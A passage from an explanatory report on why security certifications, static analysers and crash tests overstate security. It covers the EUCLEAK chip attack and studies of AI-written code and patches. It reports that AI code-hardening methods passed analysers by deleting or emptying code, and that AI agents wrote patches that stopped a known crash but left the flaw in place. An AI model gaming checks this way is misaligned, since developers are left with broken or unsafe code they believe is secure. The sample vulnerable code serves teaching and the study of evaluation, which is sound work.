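The leak was in the calculation of k⁻¹, the inverse of k. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which works by repeated division, and the time each step took depended on the numbers being divided. Roche held a probe over the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions and measured how long the steps took. As a precaution, the chip multiplied k by a random mask before inverting the result. But Roche explained in a later talk that the mask was only 32 bits long. It therefore had about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

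A known-answer test would not have caught the flaw, because every signature was correct. But Common Criteria laboratories also try to attack secure elements, and they rate the elements' resistance on a scale from 1 to 5. Roche estimates that the chips and the vulnerable code passed about 80 evaluations at level 4 or 5 between 2010 and 2024. Many of the certificates renewed earlier ones for the same chip, so these were not 80 independent attempts to find the flaw. One pair of closely related chips received seven certificates. Evaluators who already had a clean report on a piece of code had less reason to examine it from scratch.

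The evaluators also had some reason to trust the algorithm. Roche knows of no earlier attack of this kind on it, and quotes researchers who wrote in 2020 that it was considered safe because nobody had published one. He took two years, with long breaks, to get from his first observations to a working attack. But those first observations were simple. The inversion time varied from one signature to the next, which he found surprising for such a sensitive operation. The evaluators may have missed this, or noticed it and thought the mask was sufficient.

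The attack is hard to carry out. Someone has to take the YubiKey, open its case, record it for a few minutes with about €10,000 of equipment, and return it looking intact before the owner notices. For many accounts, the attacker also needs the password. SC Media UK reported that the flaw had a moderate severity rating, and Roche says it is still safer to log in with an affected YubiKey than without one.

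Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners cannot update older devices. Infineon told Roche in July that it had tested a repair, a much longer mask, and offered him a repaired chip to examine. He declined because confirming the repair would be hard without the source code, and left the job to the certification laboratories, which he says have access to it. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Nemec and colleagues say about the RSA library, though the two accounts concern different code and different years.

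### Counting vulnerabilities in certified products

A few well-known failures can't show how often certified products are vulnerable. The sec-certs project by Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and matched the products with the US national vulnerability database. A program made the matches by comparing names and version numbers, and experts who checked a sample found nearly 90% of its matches correct. An earlier study covered only EAL4+ certificates, which then made up about 40% of the total.

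The project found that some security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, which suggests that certification tracks security to some extent. But products with strict requirements are often smart cards, which do much less than an operating system and may have fewer vulnerabilities for that reason.

The count also includes only published flaws. Outsiders rarely get to study the code of a secure chip, so a chip may have few known flaws because few people have looked. The EUCLEAK flaw went uncounted for 14 years. The count can be too high as well, because a product can match a published vulnerability in a part that the laboratory never evaluated.

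### The move to FIPS 140-3

NIST has replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3, for which it began accepting submissions in September 2020. According to Secure Controls Framework's *What is FIPS 140-3 and how does it replace FIPS 140-2*, the new standard adds tests for non-invasive attacks, such as measuring a module's timing or emissions. Known-answer tests do not cover these attacks, but EUCLEAK shows that a leak can go undetected through many evaluations that look for them.

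NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a Historical List after 21 September 2026, the last day agencies could use those modules in new systems. Many replacements were not ready. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratory testing. It advised companies whose new module was not yet certified to adopt it early or keep the old one, and to record the gap as a risk either way.

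That advice is sensible because the code in an old module is no less secure the day after its certificate expires, and a new module may be safer even before it is certified. Companies that follow the advice can choose between them partly on security. But the queue also makes OpenSSL's problem worse, since a vendor that repairs a validated module may have to wait longer for approval.

### Did buyers misread the certificates?

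Defenders of certification can say that a certificate covers only a stated scope and rules out certain known errors, and that buyers are wrong to treat it as a general promise. They are sometimes clearly right. Janovsky and colleagues cite a study by Shapiro of a version of Windows certified at EAL4, whose evaluation assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. A company that relied on this certificate when it connected Windows to the open internet had misread it.

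The defence is weaker for OpenSSL. The certificate was accurate in the narrow sense that the generator had passed the required tests. But a buyer could reasonably expect a validated generator to run, and would have struggled to learn from the certificate that the tests avoided the code used in practice.

That excuse fails for ROCA, because the purpose of a key generator is to generate keys that nobody can guess. The security company RSA offered a better one in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), which calls the mathematical flaw subtle and only recently discovered. Evaluators can't be expected to foresee every attack, but Nemec and colleagues noticed that Infineon's method resembled a published one by Joye and Paillier, which chooses a random value where Infineon always used 65537. The published method does not have this flaw. An evaluator who compared the two could have asked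 why Infineon had removed some of the randomness, though that question is easier to think of in hindsight.

The scope of the certificates does not excuse missing EUCLEAK either, since they covered attackers who had physical possession of the chip. The novelty of the attack is a better excuse here than it was for ROCA, because specialists had considered the algorithm safe. Novelty does not excuse the failure of the Taiwanese cards, because a random-number generator that repeats 0 0 1 has failed in a familiar way.

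Most people who depend on a certificate did not buy the certified product and never see the document that defines the certificate's scope. The Taiwanese authority that issued the cards told cardholders in its public FAQ that the private key was stored inside the card "without leakage", and cited the FIPS certification in the same answer. Cardholders who believed this had trusted the authority's account of the certificate rather than misread it themselves.

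## AI-written code judged by static analysis

Researchers who study the safety of AI-written code have thousands of short programs to judge, so they usually use a static analyser, a tool that reads code for flaws without running it. If the analyser reports nothing, they count the program as secure. Several teams have used this measure to argue that their methods make AI models write safer code. But when other researchers also ran the programs, many of those counted as secure did not work.

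### How an analyser finds a flaw

These studies most often use CodeQL, an analyser from the code-hosting company GitHub. It has separate rules for different types of flaw, and many of them trace data through a program. These rules specify sources, where text from outside enters, and sinks, operations that are dangerous if an outsider controls their input. CodeQL reports a flaw when it finds a path from a source to a sink with no step that makes the data safe.

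The function below belongs to a website and lists the files in a folder that the visitor names.

```python
def list_folder():
    path = request.args["path"]              # source: text from the visitor
    command = "ls -l " + path
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True,    # sink: a shell runs it
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The `ls` program lists files. With `shell=True`, the server passes the whole line to a shell, which treats text as commands. A visitor could add a second command after the folder's name, and the server would run that too. This flaw is called command injection. An analyser can detect it by following the visitor's text from `request.args` to `path`, then to `command`, and then to the call that runs it.

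A real repair changes how the function calls `ls`:

```python
    result = subprocess.run(["ls", "-l", "--", path],
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
```

No shell reads the visitor's text any more. The `ls` program receives it as the name of one folder, and the website still works. But a much simpler change also gets rid of the warning:

```python
def list_folder():
    return ""
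```

The analyser correctly reports no command injection here, because the function no longer runs any commands. It can't detect that the website has lost a feature, because it has no information about what the function was for.

Even the repaired version may be unsafe. Any visitor can list any folder the web server can read, and whether that is a flaw depends on who is meant to see them. Missing permission checks are hard for an analyser to find because the code may contain no dangerous line to trace data to. A database query that fetches invoice 1042 looks the same whether or not the person asking owns the invoice. Some analysers look for access-control mistakes, but a rule has to specify which check each operation needs, and that differs from app to app. Lovable's scanner had the same difficulty with tables that might or might not be public.

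Analysers also miss patterns that their rules don't describe. If a program runs commands through a little-known library, the rules may not list that library as a sink, in which case the analyser treats the path as harmless. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) points out that CodeQL's rules cover only part of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of flaw types, and can be incomplete even for the types they cover.

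Dai and his co-authors' example of a flaw that CodeQL missed is debatable, though. The task was to run a backup script supplied by the user and log the result. The AI's code ran the script without checking it for malicious commands, and CodeQL reported nothing. Dai and his co-authors call this command injection, but the task required running the user's script. This is a flaw only if untrusted people can supply scripts, which a reader can't tell from the function.

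### Four methods and three analysers

The study tested four methods of making AI models write safer code. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model further on examples of secure and vulnerable code. CodeGuard+ leaves the model unchanged but steers it towards secure code as it generates each piece of text, and adds security hints to the prompt. PromSec runs an analyser, such as the open-source tool Bandit, on the model's code. If the analyser finds a flaw, a second neural network alters the code, the model turns the altered code into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats until the analyser finds nothing. PromSec therefore optimises directly for passing the analyser, while the two training methods do so only indirectly, if researchers choose between versions by their analyser scores.

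Earlier studies had mostly tested whether code was secure on one set of tasks and whether it worked on another, so a method could do well on both even if it wrote useless code for the security tasks. Dai and colleagues measured both on the same code. They used 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,201 from another collection, all with unit tests, which check small pieces of code against known answers. They applied the methods to five small open models (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral and StarCoder), and also applied PromSec to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. All of these models are now old.

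Three analysers gave widely different results on the same code. Of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote after SafeCoder training, CodeQL found no problems in 98.8%, Bandit in 74.8%, and Bearer in 65.4%. Some of the gap may arise because some analysers are stricter than others. Bearer's most frequent finding, with 200 occurrences, was the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, which can be harmless if, for example, the program uses it only to generate a file name.

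The researchers examined a random sample of programs by hand to find out which tool was right, and asked two large AI models to judge the same sample. Their published counts cover 42 programs, 21 of which had a real flaw.

| Judge | Flawed programs it flagged | Sound programs it flagged | Clean reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 19 of 40 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 18 of 37 |
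| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 1 of 4 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | No clean reports |

Half the programs in this sample were flawed. Among those that CodeQL passed, 48% were flawed, so a pass was almost no evidence of security, although both flaws that CodeQL reported were real. Llama caught every flaw, but only because it flagged every program, so its flags did not help separate flawed programs from sound ones. The sample was small and came from one model using one method, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

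### Programs that passed because they did less

The results for GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench show what happened when the researchers required code to be both clean and working.

| Share of the 1,140 programs | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No findings from CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| No findings from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| No findings from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Passes every unit test | 50.8% | 31.7% |
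| Passes every unit test, with no findings from any of the three | 32.2% | 24.5% |

Bandit and Bearer both reported fewer flaws, but there were also fewer programs that anyone could safely use. Bearer's score rose almost as much as Bandit's, which suggests that PromSec had not merely found the blind spots of Bandit, the kind of tool it runs in its loop. Deleting code would explain both increases, because there is less to flag in a shorter program.

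Dai and colleagues read the code and found many deletions. Their published percentages imply that DeepSeek-Coder on its own wrote 146 programs that worked but were flagged by the analysers. PromSec turned 63 of these into programs that passed the scan but no longer worked, in 58 cases by simply removing the code with the flaw. Across all four methods, removed code accounted for 143 of 183 such cases. In one, CodeGuard+ left only the import lines and the function's name. Some of the other programs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. In eight cases, the program was still vulnerable and the analysers had missed it.

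But removing flawed lines can't explain all the damage. Without PromSec, GPT-3.5 wrote 367 working programs with no findings, and 115 of these stopped working when PromSec was used, still with no findings. Of the 212 working programs that did have findings, only 43 ended up broken and without findings. The analysers had found nothing to remove from the 115, so PromSec also made the model worse at ordinary programming. A developer who watched only the security score would not have noticed, because broken code doesn't lower it.

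The methods sometimes introduced flaws as well. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a safe program to copy a spreadsheet, but with CodeGuard+ its program copied the file through a shell command, which allowed command injection.

CodeGuard+ did better than the other methods, raising the share of clean, working programs for CodeLlama and Mistral. However, the researchers chose its hints based on the flaws that the analysers had found in each model's original code, an advantage that ordinary users wouldn't have. The second set of tasks, whose unit tests were written by an AI model, is also less informative than BigCodeBench. Even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of the tasks, which left little room for the methods to lower the pass rate.

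*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found larger gaps when it retested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs as secure, but only 15.5% both worked and satisfied every analyser. The corresponding shares were 54.6% and 10.2% for SafeCoder, and 66.3% and 7.0% for SVEN. These gaps include broken programs as well as flaws that only the other analysers reported, so they do not measure how much CodeQL alone misses.

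### Three scores and a ten-sample example

Three scores are enough to describe the problem. The security rate is the share of programs with no static analysis findings. Pass@1 is the chance that a program picked at random from those the model wrote for a task passes the functional tests. Secure-pass@1 is the chance that it passes the tests and also has no findings. Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task, first on its own and then with a method meant to make its code safer.

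| | Model alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Works, no findings | 5 | 4 |
| Works, has findings | 3 | 0 |
| Broken, no findings | 1 | 5 |
| Broken, has findings | 1 | 1 |
| **Security rate** | 60% | 90% |
| **Pass@1** | 80% | 40% |
| **Secure-pass@1** | 50% | 40% |

The method emptied the three working programs that had findings and broke one good program. The security rate rose from 60% to 90%, but the chance of getting a clean, working program fell from 50% to 40%.

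The other two scores don't determine the joint score. If 90% of programs have no findings and 40% work, the share that meet both conditions could be anywhere from 30% to 40%. If the two rates come from different tasks, those limits don't apply.

Some papers also report the share of working programs that are secure. In the example, this share rises from five out of eight to four out of four, even though the method reduces the number of secure, working programs from five to four. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, where they tested a method called DeepGuard on the model StarCoder2-3B. The secure share of working code rose from 68.5% to 99.2%, while secure-pass@1 fell from 61.2% to 59.5%.

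Researchers often let the model try more than once. If it writes n programs for a task and c of them are good, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs is good is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the joint score, c counts only programs that work and have no findings. With two tries, the joint score in the example falls from 78% to 67%. These are higher than the one-try scores, but they only help someone who can tell which of the two programs is the good one.

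Dai and colleagues also proposed a joint score that gives partial credit, because a program that fails one test may need only a small correction. A program with any finding gets zero, and one without findings gets (eᵗ − 1)/(e − 1), where t is the share of tests it passes. Passing half the tests earns 0.38 rather than 0.5. GPT-3.5 still did worse with PromSec on this score, getting 0.38 with it and 0.44 without.

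### Joint scores in 2026

Joint scores have since become common, and they can reverse a ranking. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. INDICT, which has AI critics comment on the code, had the highest security rate, 84.4%, up from 68.7% for the model alone. It also had the lowest joint score, 40.4%, down from 61.2%, because fewer than half of its programs worked. The paper's own method, also called SEEK, had a slightly lower security rate than INDICT but a joint score of 69.5%.

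Wang and colleagues argue that researchers must measure security and function on the same code, and found only two earlier papers in their comparison that did. When they re-scored older methods on both together, the results were more favorable than those of Dai and his co-authors. SafeCoder, for example, raised the joint score of the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder from 60.0% to 75.3%. However, the main comparison used only 17 tasks, all involving types of flaw that the training examples covered, and relied on CodeQL alone to check security. The methods may therefore help with the flaws they were built for but still do harm across a broad range of programming tasks.

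The SEEK team also relied on CodeQL for their joint scores. Like Wang's team, they used the CodeGuard+ tasks, which come from the same work as the method of that name. Each task has unit tests and a CodeQL check for the flaw that a careless programmer would probably introduce. This specific check may be more reliable than a general scan. The unit tests stop an empty function from scoring, but they don't detect security flaws that CodeQL misses.

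Some studies still score security and function separately. For a second set of 837 tasks, Gadey and colleagues report only how often an analyser found no insecure practice. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses CodeQL to measure security and a separate set of ordinary programming problems to measure function, though it adds a joint check on CodeGuard+. It leaves programs that don't compile out of the security rate, which removes most gibberish, but an empty function compiles and so still counts as secure.

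### Benchmarks that attack the running program

Other researchers have replaced the analyser with behavioural tests. *BAXBENCH* (2025) tests models on writing the server side of a web application, with 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios. The benchmark checks whether each program works and then attacks it. OpenAI's o1 did best in the original results, with 62% of its programs correct. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, which an analyser's warning can't do. But o1 dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

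CWEval is a set of 119 small coding tasks in five programming languages that tests function and security by running the code. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, gave the tasks to Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the strongest current models, without mentioning security. Its code passed both kinds of test 81.2% of the time. About 4% of its working programs failed the security tests, compared with 29% for four smaller open models.

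Attempts to help the models had mixed results. CodeGuarder, which shows the model examples of vulnerable and repaired code, lowered Sonnet's joint score to 69.6%, mostly because fewer of its programs worked. The researchers' own system, SecGent, raised the score to 92.1%. It writes one functional test and one security test before writing any code. It accepts a repair only if the code passes a test it previously failed and still passes every test it passed before. SecGent doesn't use the benchmark's own tests in this process, so it can't adjust its code to pass them.

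Behavioural security tests, which attack the running program, can't detect a missing feature, so they need functional tests beside them just as much as an analyser does. One CWEval task asks for a function that lists a folder, much like the example above. When the open model GPT-OSS tried it with a prompt tuned for secure code, all five of its programs withstood the attacks, but only one worked. One of the others rejected every full path, including those of folders it was supposed to list.

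Larger tasks are much harder. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that asks them to add 186 features to real software projects without mentioning security. Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 11.8% of the tasks correctly and securely, and 79.3% of its solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure.

That model is old, but newer ones still score much lower on security than on function. The *Agent Security League*, an extension of SusVibes by the security company Endor Labs, lists results up to 30 May 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the best security score at 24.0%, and scored 84.9% for function. In OpenAI's own tool, Codex, the same model scored 62.6% for function and 22.4% for security, so the choice of tool affected function much more than security. A later Endor Labs post, *Fable 5.1 takes the top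 spot*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on both scores.

The scores of 81.2% on CWEval and 24.0% on the league are compatible because a CWEval task is a single function, while a SusVibes task involves a large existing project. SusVibes also bases its tasks on real security flaws that developers later fixed, so human programmers had made mistakes in these places too. The league's score is therefore not an estimate of how much AI-written code is safe in general.

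A model may also have seen public fixes in training. Endor Labs leaves tasks that are unfair for other reasons out of the ranking but keeps them as traps. When an agent passes one, Endor Labs looks more closely at how it reached its answer. In the Fable 5.1 run, this revealed that an agent had recalled a known fix and then changed it, which comparing the final code would have missed. Endor Labs sells security products and so benefits from low scores, but its concern about memorised answers applies to any benchmark built from public code.

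Security tests can also be too weak to detect the flaws they are meant to catch. A test that never fails, for example, would make every model look safe. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes how the CodeSecEval benchmark guards against this. Each task has an insecure and a secure version of the code, and the code was revised until the insecure version failed at least one security test and the secure version passed every test.

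### How much trust a clean report deserves

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) describes static analysis as the most popular way to check security during development. It reviews 246 analysers from research papers published up to the end of 2024. Together these tools can detect 161 types of weakness, while the CWE catalogue lists more than 900, though some of the rest are broad categories or hardware faults that a code analyser would not look for. Most of the tools cover only a few types, usually injection and memory errors, so a clean report from one of them does not rule out most other flaws.

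Developers would struggle to learn the limitations of static analysis tools from the papers that present them. A survey by Hermann and colleagues found that many of these papers do not state their tool's limitations, and that researchers evaluated the tools on their own small benchmarks. The survey also found that the flaws the tools detect are rarely exploitable, so a team may spend a lot of time on harmless warnings and still miss serious problems.

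The survey covers only tools, so it can't show how many developers treat a clean report as proof of security. Research on AI coding assistants is closer to that question, but its results conflict. Wang and colleagues cite studies suggesting that programmers with an assistant can write more vulnerable code while becoming more confident that it is secure. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which assistants helped novices write working code without making it less secure. Neither result shows how people react to a clean scan.

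The evidence about researchers is better, and as experts they should be harder to fool. In a series of papers, they counted code as secure if CodeQL found no problems in it. They had a practical reason, since few sets of security tasks came with unit tests, but they could have run the generated code on a few tasks or read some of it. Either check would easily have revealed an empty function, which CodeQL would pass.

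### The case for static analysis

The alternatives to static analysis also have faults. Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, and their results vary. The two AI judges in the 2025 study flagged nearly everything. Attacking a program requires someone to write the attack, often a different one for each task. A static analyser applies the same rules to any number of programs, gives the same answer each time, and can run while a developer is writing the code. It can also examine parts of a program that no test reaches. Hermann and colleagues note that human testers may overlook simple flaws that a tool would find systematically.

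Developers have good reason to run an analyser and act on what it finds. If CodeQL traces a visitor's text into a shell command, a developer should take the warning seriously. Injection flaws are common and dangerous, and a rule written once can catch them in millions of programs. But these benefits don't justify treating an absence of warnings as a sign of security, as the studies of AI-written code mistakenly did.

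The worst part of mistaking a passed check for security is easy to correct. Egli and Balebako run the functional tests first and analyse only the code that passes them, so an empty function never reaches the analyser. The analyser can still miss flaws in the code that does.

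## AI-written security patches judged by tests

A repair for a known flaw should be easier to judge than a new program, because someone has usually already found an input that triggers the flaw. Running the repaired program on that input gives more direct evidence than static analysis, but it tests only one way to reach the flaw. AI systems often write patches that stop the known crash but leave the flaw in place or break something else.

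### The usual gate for a patch

Testers find many of these flaws by fuzzing, which means using a tool to run a program on many generated inputs and keep any that crash it. They usually build the program with a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory and reports where this happened.

An automatic repair system takes the program, the crashing input and the crash report, and asks an AI model for a patch. One such system, *ContraFix* (2026), accepts a patch only if the project builds, the original crashing input and any available variants no longer trigger the flaw, and the tests for existing features still pass. If a patch fails, the system gives the model the error messages and asks for another.

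This gate includes a behavioural test, so it is much stronger than a check that a patch exists. But the loop also creates optimisation pressure, because it stops at the first patch that passes, even if the flaw remains.

### Two patches for the same overflow

The C function below prepares text for a spreadsheet file. It puts quotation marks around the text and doubles any quotation marks inside it, as the file format requires.

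```c
char *csv_field(const char *text) {
    size_t size = strlen(text) + 3;        /* two outer quotes and a final zero */
    char *out = malloc(size);
    char *p = out;
    *p++ = '"';
    for (; *text; text++) {
        if (*text == '"') *p++ = '"';      /* no room for this extra quote */
        *p++ = *text;
    }
    *p++ = '"';
    *p = '\0';
    return out;
}
```

The length calculation leaves no room for the doubled quotation marks. Text without quotation marks fits exactly, but each quotation mark makes the function write one more byte past the end of the memory it reserved. Someone who submits text with hundreds of them could overwrite other data.

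Suppose a fuzzer reports a crash on the text `"A"`. One patch corrects the calculation:

```c
    size_t size = 2 * strlen(text) + 3;    /* room for every character to double */
```

The other leaves it alone and adds an early exit at the top of the function:

```c
    if (text[0] == '"') return NULL;       /* give up if the text starts with a quote */
```

| Text | Original function | Corrected length | Early exit |
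|---|---|---|---|
| `pipe` (an existing test) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| `"A"` (the reported crash) | Writes 2 bytes too many | Correct | No crash, but no output |
| `5" pipe` | Writes 1 byte too many | Correct | Writes 1 byte too many |

Both patches pass the gate, which checks what the program outputs for `pipe` but, for `"A"`, checks only whether the program still crashes. The existing tests are unlikely to expose the early exit, because a test containing a quotation mark would probably have revealed the flaw before the fuzzer did.

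The early exit is wrong in two ways. Any text with a quotation mark further along can still trigger the overflow, which a tester could discover by trying more inputs like the reported one. The early exit also discards legitimate text that starts with a quotation mark, and a tester has to know what the function should have returned to notice this.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patch with both faults, written by an AI agent for mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array, but a mistake in one condition sometimes left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array. The developers corrected the condition, while the agent added a check where the program had crashed. That check covered only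 one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar operation on arrays could still misread memory. If the first argument happened to be an array, the program got past the check and calculated with the wrong arguments without reporting an error.

### Meta's AutoPatchBench

Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 flaws that fuzzing had found in real C and C++ programs. It also published initial results for several AI models on an easier subset of 113 flaws, where the cause of each crash lies within a single function. Meta's repair system could make several attempts at fixing a flaw, and it tested only whether the patched program built and whether the reported input still crashed it.

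The models produced a passing patch for about 60% of the flaws. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared it with the same program containing the developers' own repair. A script ran both versions on inputs from the fuzzing and checked whether variables and return values matched after the patched code had run. After these checks, only 5% to 11% of the flaws still had an acceptable patch. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

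Security experts also read 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's own model, that had passed the fuzzing, and accepted five. The comparison with the reference accepted 12, including the same five and seven that the experts had rejected, so most of the patches in this sample that passed every automatic check were wrong. One possible reason the comparison accepted those seven is that it counted two programs as equivalent if the analysis of both ran out of time.

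Meta noticed that models wrote superficial patches more often when it asked them to retry within the same attempt. It suggests letting a model answer that it can't fix the flaw, though this might lower the success rate. Meta also proposes using its tools to reward models during training. This would make the quality of the check more important, because a model rewarded only for stopping the reported crash would learn that an early exit is as good as a repair.

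### Current agents on PatchBench

Meta's study used models from early 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues tested much newer models on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The agents they tested included OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands, which can run models from any company.

| Agent and model | Reported crash stopped | No related input crashes | Also behaves correctly |
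|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents in the study, success rates based on the reported crash alone were on average 1.83 times as high as those based on all the checks. The crash test also ranked models wrongly. In OpenHands, the older GPT-5 did almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the crash test and better than Claude Opus 4.8, but it solved fewer flaws than either when the researchers applied every check.

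To find related inputs, the researchers ran one fuzzer that started from the reported crash and stayed close to its path through the program, and another that explored more widely. The first usually produced far more new crashing inputs, with a median of 33 per flaw compared with four for the second. Ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing, as in Meta's study, may therefore miss many ways around a patch. To check behaviour, the researchers compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a reference repair they had reviewed by hand. They also ran the project's own tests.

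The flaws were deliberately difficult, because the right place to repair each one was outside the functions listed in the crash report. The results therefore don't estimate how often agents fail on typical flaws. But agents do tend to patch the listed functions. On SEC-bench, an older set of 300 flaws, 81% of the patches that Codex wrote with GPT-5.6 Sol changed at least one of them. Even for the 92 flaws that the developers had repaired elsewhere, 64% of the patches did.

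A passing patch may also be memorized. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the patches from three agents were nearly identical to the developers' published ones. These patches may be good, but they are weak evidence that the agents could repair new flaws. PatchBench moves old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrites the surrounding code so that the published patches no longer fit.

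### Do the project's existing tests close the gap?

The first column of the PatchBench results leaves out part of the usual checks on a patch, the project's existing tests. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) included them. Its benchmark, PVBench, contains 209 flaws from 20 open-source projects. Three repair systems tried to fix each flaw five times with each of two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

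The systems produced 2,952 patches that stopped the reported crash and passed the existing tests. The researchers then ran the tests that the developers had written when they fixed each flaw. These tests usually start from the crashing input and specify what the program should do with it. The patches failed in 1,250 cases (42.3%).

One case involved `range()`, a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed when it treated an endpoint of another type as a string. The developers' patch sent mixed types to the code for numbers, while the AI's patch raised an error unless both endpoints were strings. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But PHP allows mixed types, and `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of one. With the AI's patch, the program stopped with an error message instead.

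More than half of the failing patches (680) broke the program's specification in this way. Another 515 changed a different function from the one the developers repaired, which the researchers take as a sign that the system misunderstood the cause of the flaw. For 28% of the flaws, every patch that passed the usual checks failed the developers' tests, so generating more patches and picking any that passed would not have helped.

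The developers' tests missed some bad patches too. The researchers read the 1,702 patches that passed and judged 74% equivalent to the developers' own and another 16% correct but slower or harder to follow. The remaining 10% worked around a safety check instead of correcting the error that triggered it. By their counts, only about 52% of the patches that passed the usual validation were correct.

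### Patches in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition, explains how the organisers judged patches in the final. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source projects containing 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted.

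A patch had to preserve the program's functions and withstand the crashing inputs submitted by every team. A patch that blocked only the input its own team had found could therefore fail on another team's input. The organisers also reduced a team's score on a project if too many of its submissions were wrong. The reduction grew with the share of wrong submissions and was only 6% when half were wrong, but it still affected the ranking. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, then lost 16.3 points and finished third, behind Trail of Bits.

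This is a better incentive than the one for payment-card scanners, whose customers may prefer a lenient result, but it didn't eliminate wrong patches. Team Atlanta, the winner, had a patch accuracy of 83.8%, and Trail of Bits had 79.2%. Shellphish reached 100%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering. However, it earned only about a third as many points for patches as Team Atlanta, and technical faults in its system may explain some of that difference.

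The researchers later tested Claude Code and a minimal patching agent from Team Atlanta's system on the same flaws. Experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks, which included crash and functional tests, and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the minimal agent. One rejected patch stopped a crash in an image program but produced the wrong colours at the edges of the picture. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a similar model, so current agents may do better.

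Human programmers also write defective patches. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a study in which about 12% of security patches were defective. Some 7% did not fully fix the flaw, and 5% introduced a new one. Team Atlanta's 16% error rate is not far above that, but the comparison is rough because the studies covered different flaws and judged patches differently.

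### When a strict test rejects a good patch

Requiring an AI's patch to match a trusted repair is an imperfect remedy because a flaw often has more than one correct fix. In the spreadsheet example, a developer could count the quotation marks and reserve exactly the memory needed. The patch that reserves room for every character to double is just as safe and produces the same text, but its value of `size` is different. If the function also reported that value to the rest of the program, a comparison like Meta's could reject one of the two patches.

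Shen and colleagues criticise Meta's method because programs that behave identically can have different intermediate values. Meta's own small sample contains no example of this problem, as the comparison accepted all five patches that the experts had accepted. PatchBench reduces the risk by comparing only final outputs, and only on harmless inputs, because a patch may either reject an input that used to cause a crash or process it safely.

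Requiring an AI-written patch to match the text of the developers' patch would be stricter still, and it would reject some correct patches. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of correct AI-written patches do the same thing as the developers' patch with different code.

Developers' tests can also fail patches that are safe. Some tests in PVBench check the exact wording of an error message, so a patch that safely rejected the same input with a different message would fail. Yu and colleagues sorted all 1,250 failing patches into types of mistake, with no category for acceptable alternatives. The true share of bad patches among those that passed the usual checks may therefore be somewhat below 42.3%, before counting bad patches that the developers' tests missed.

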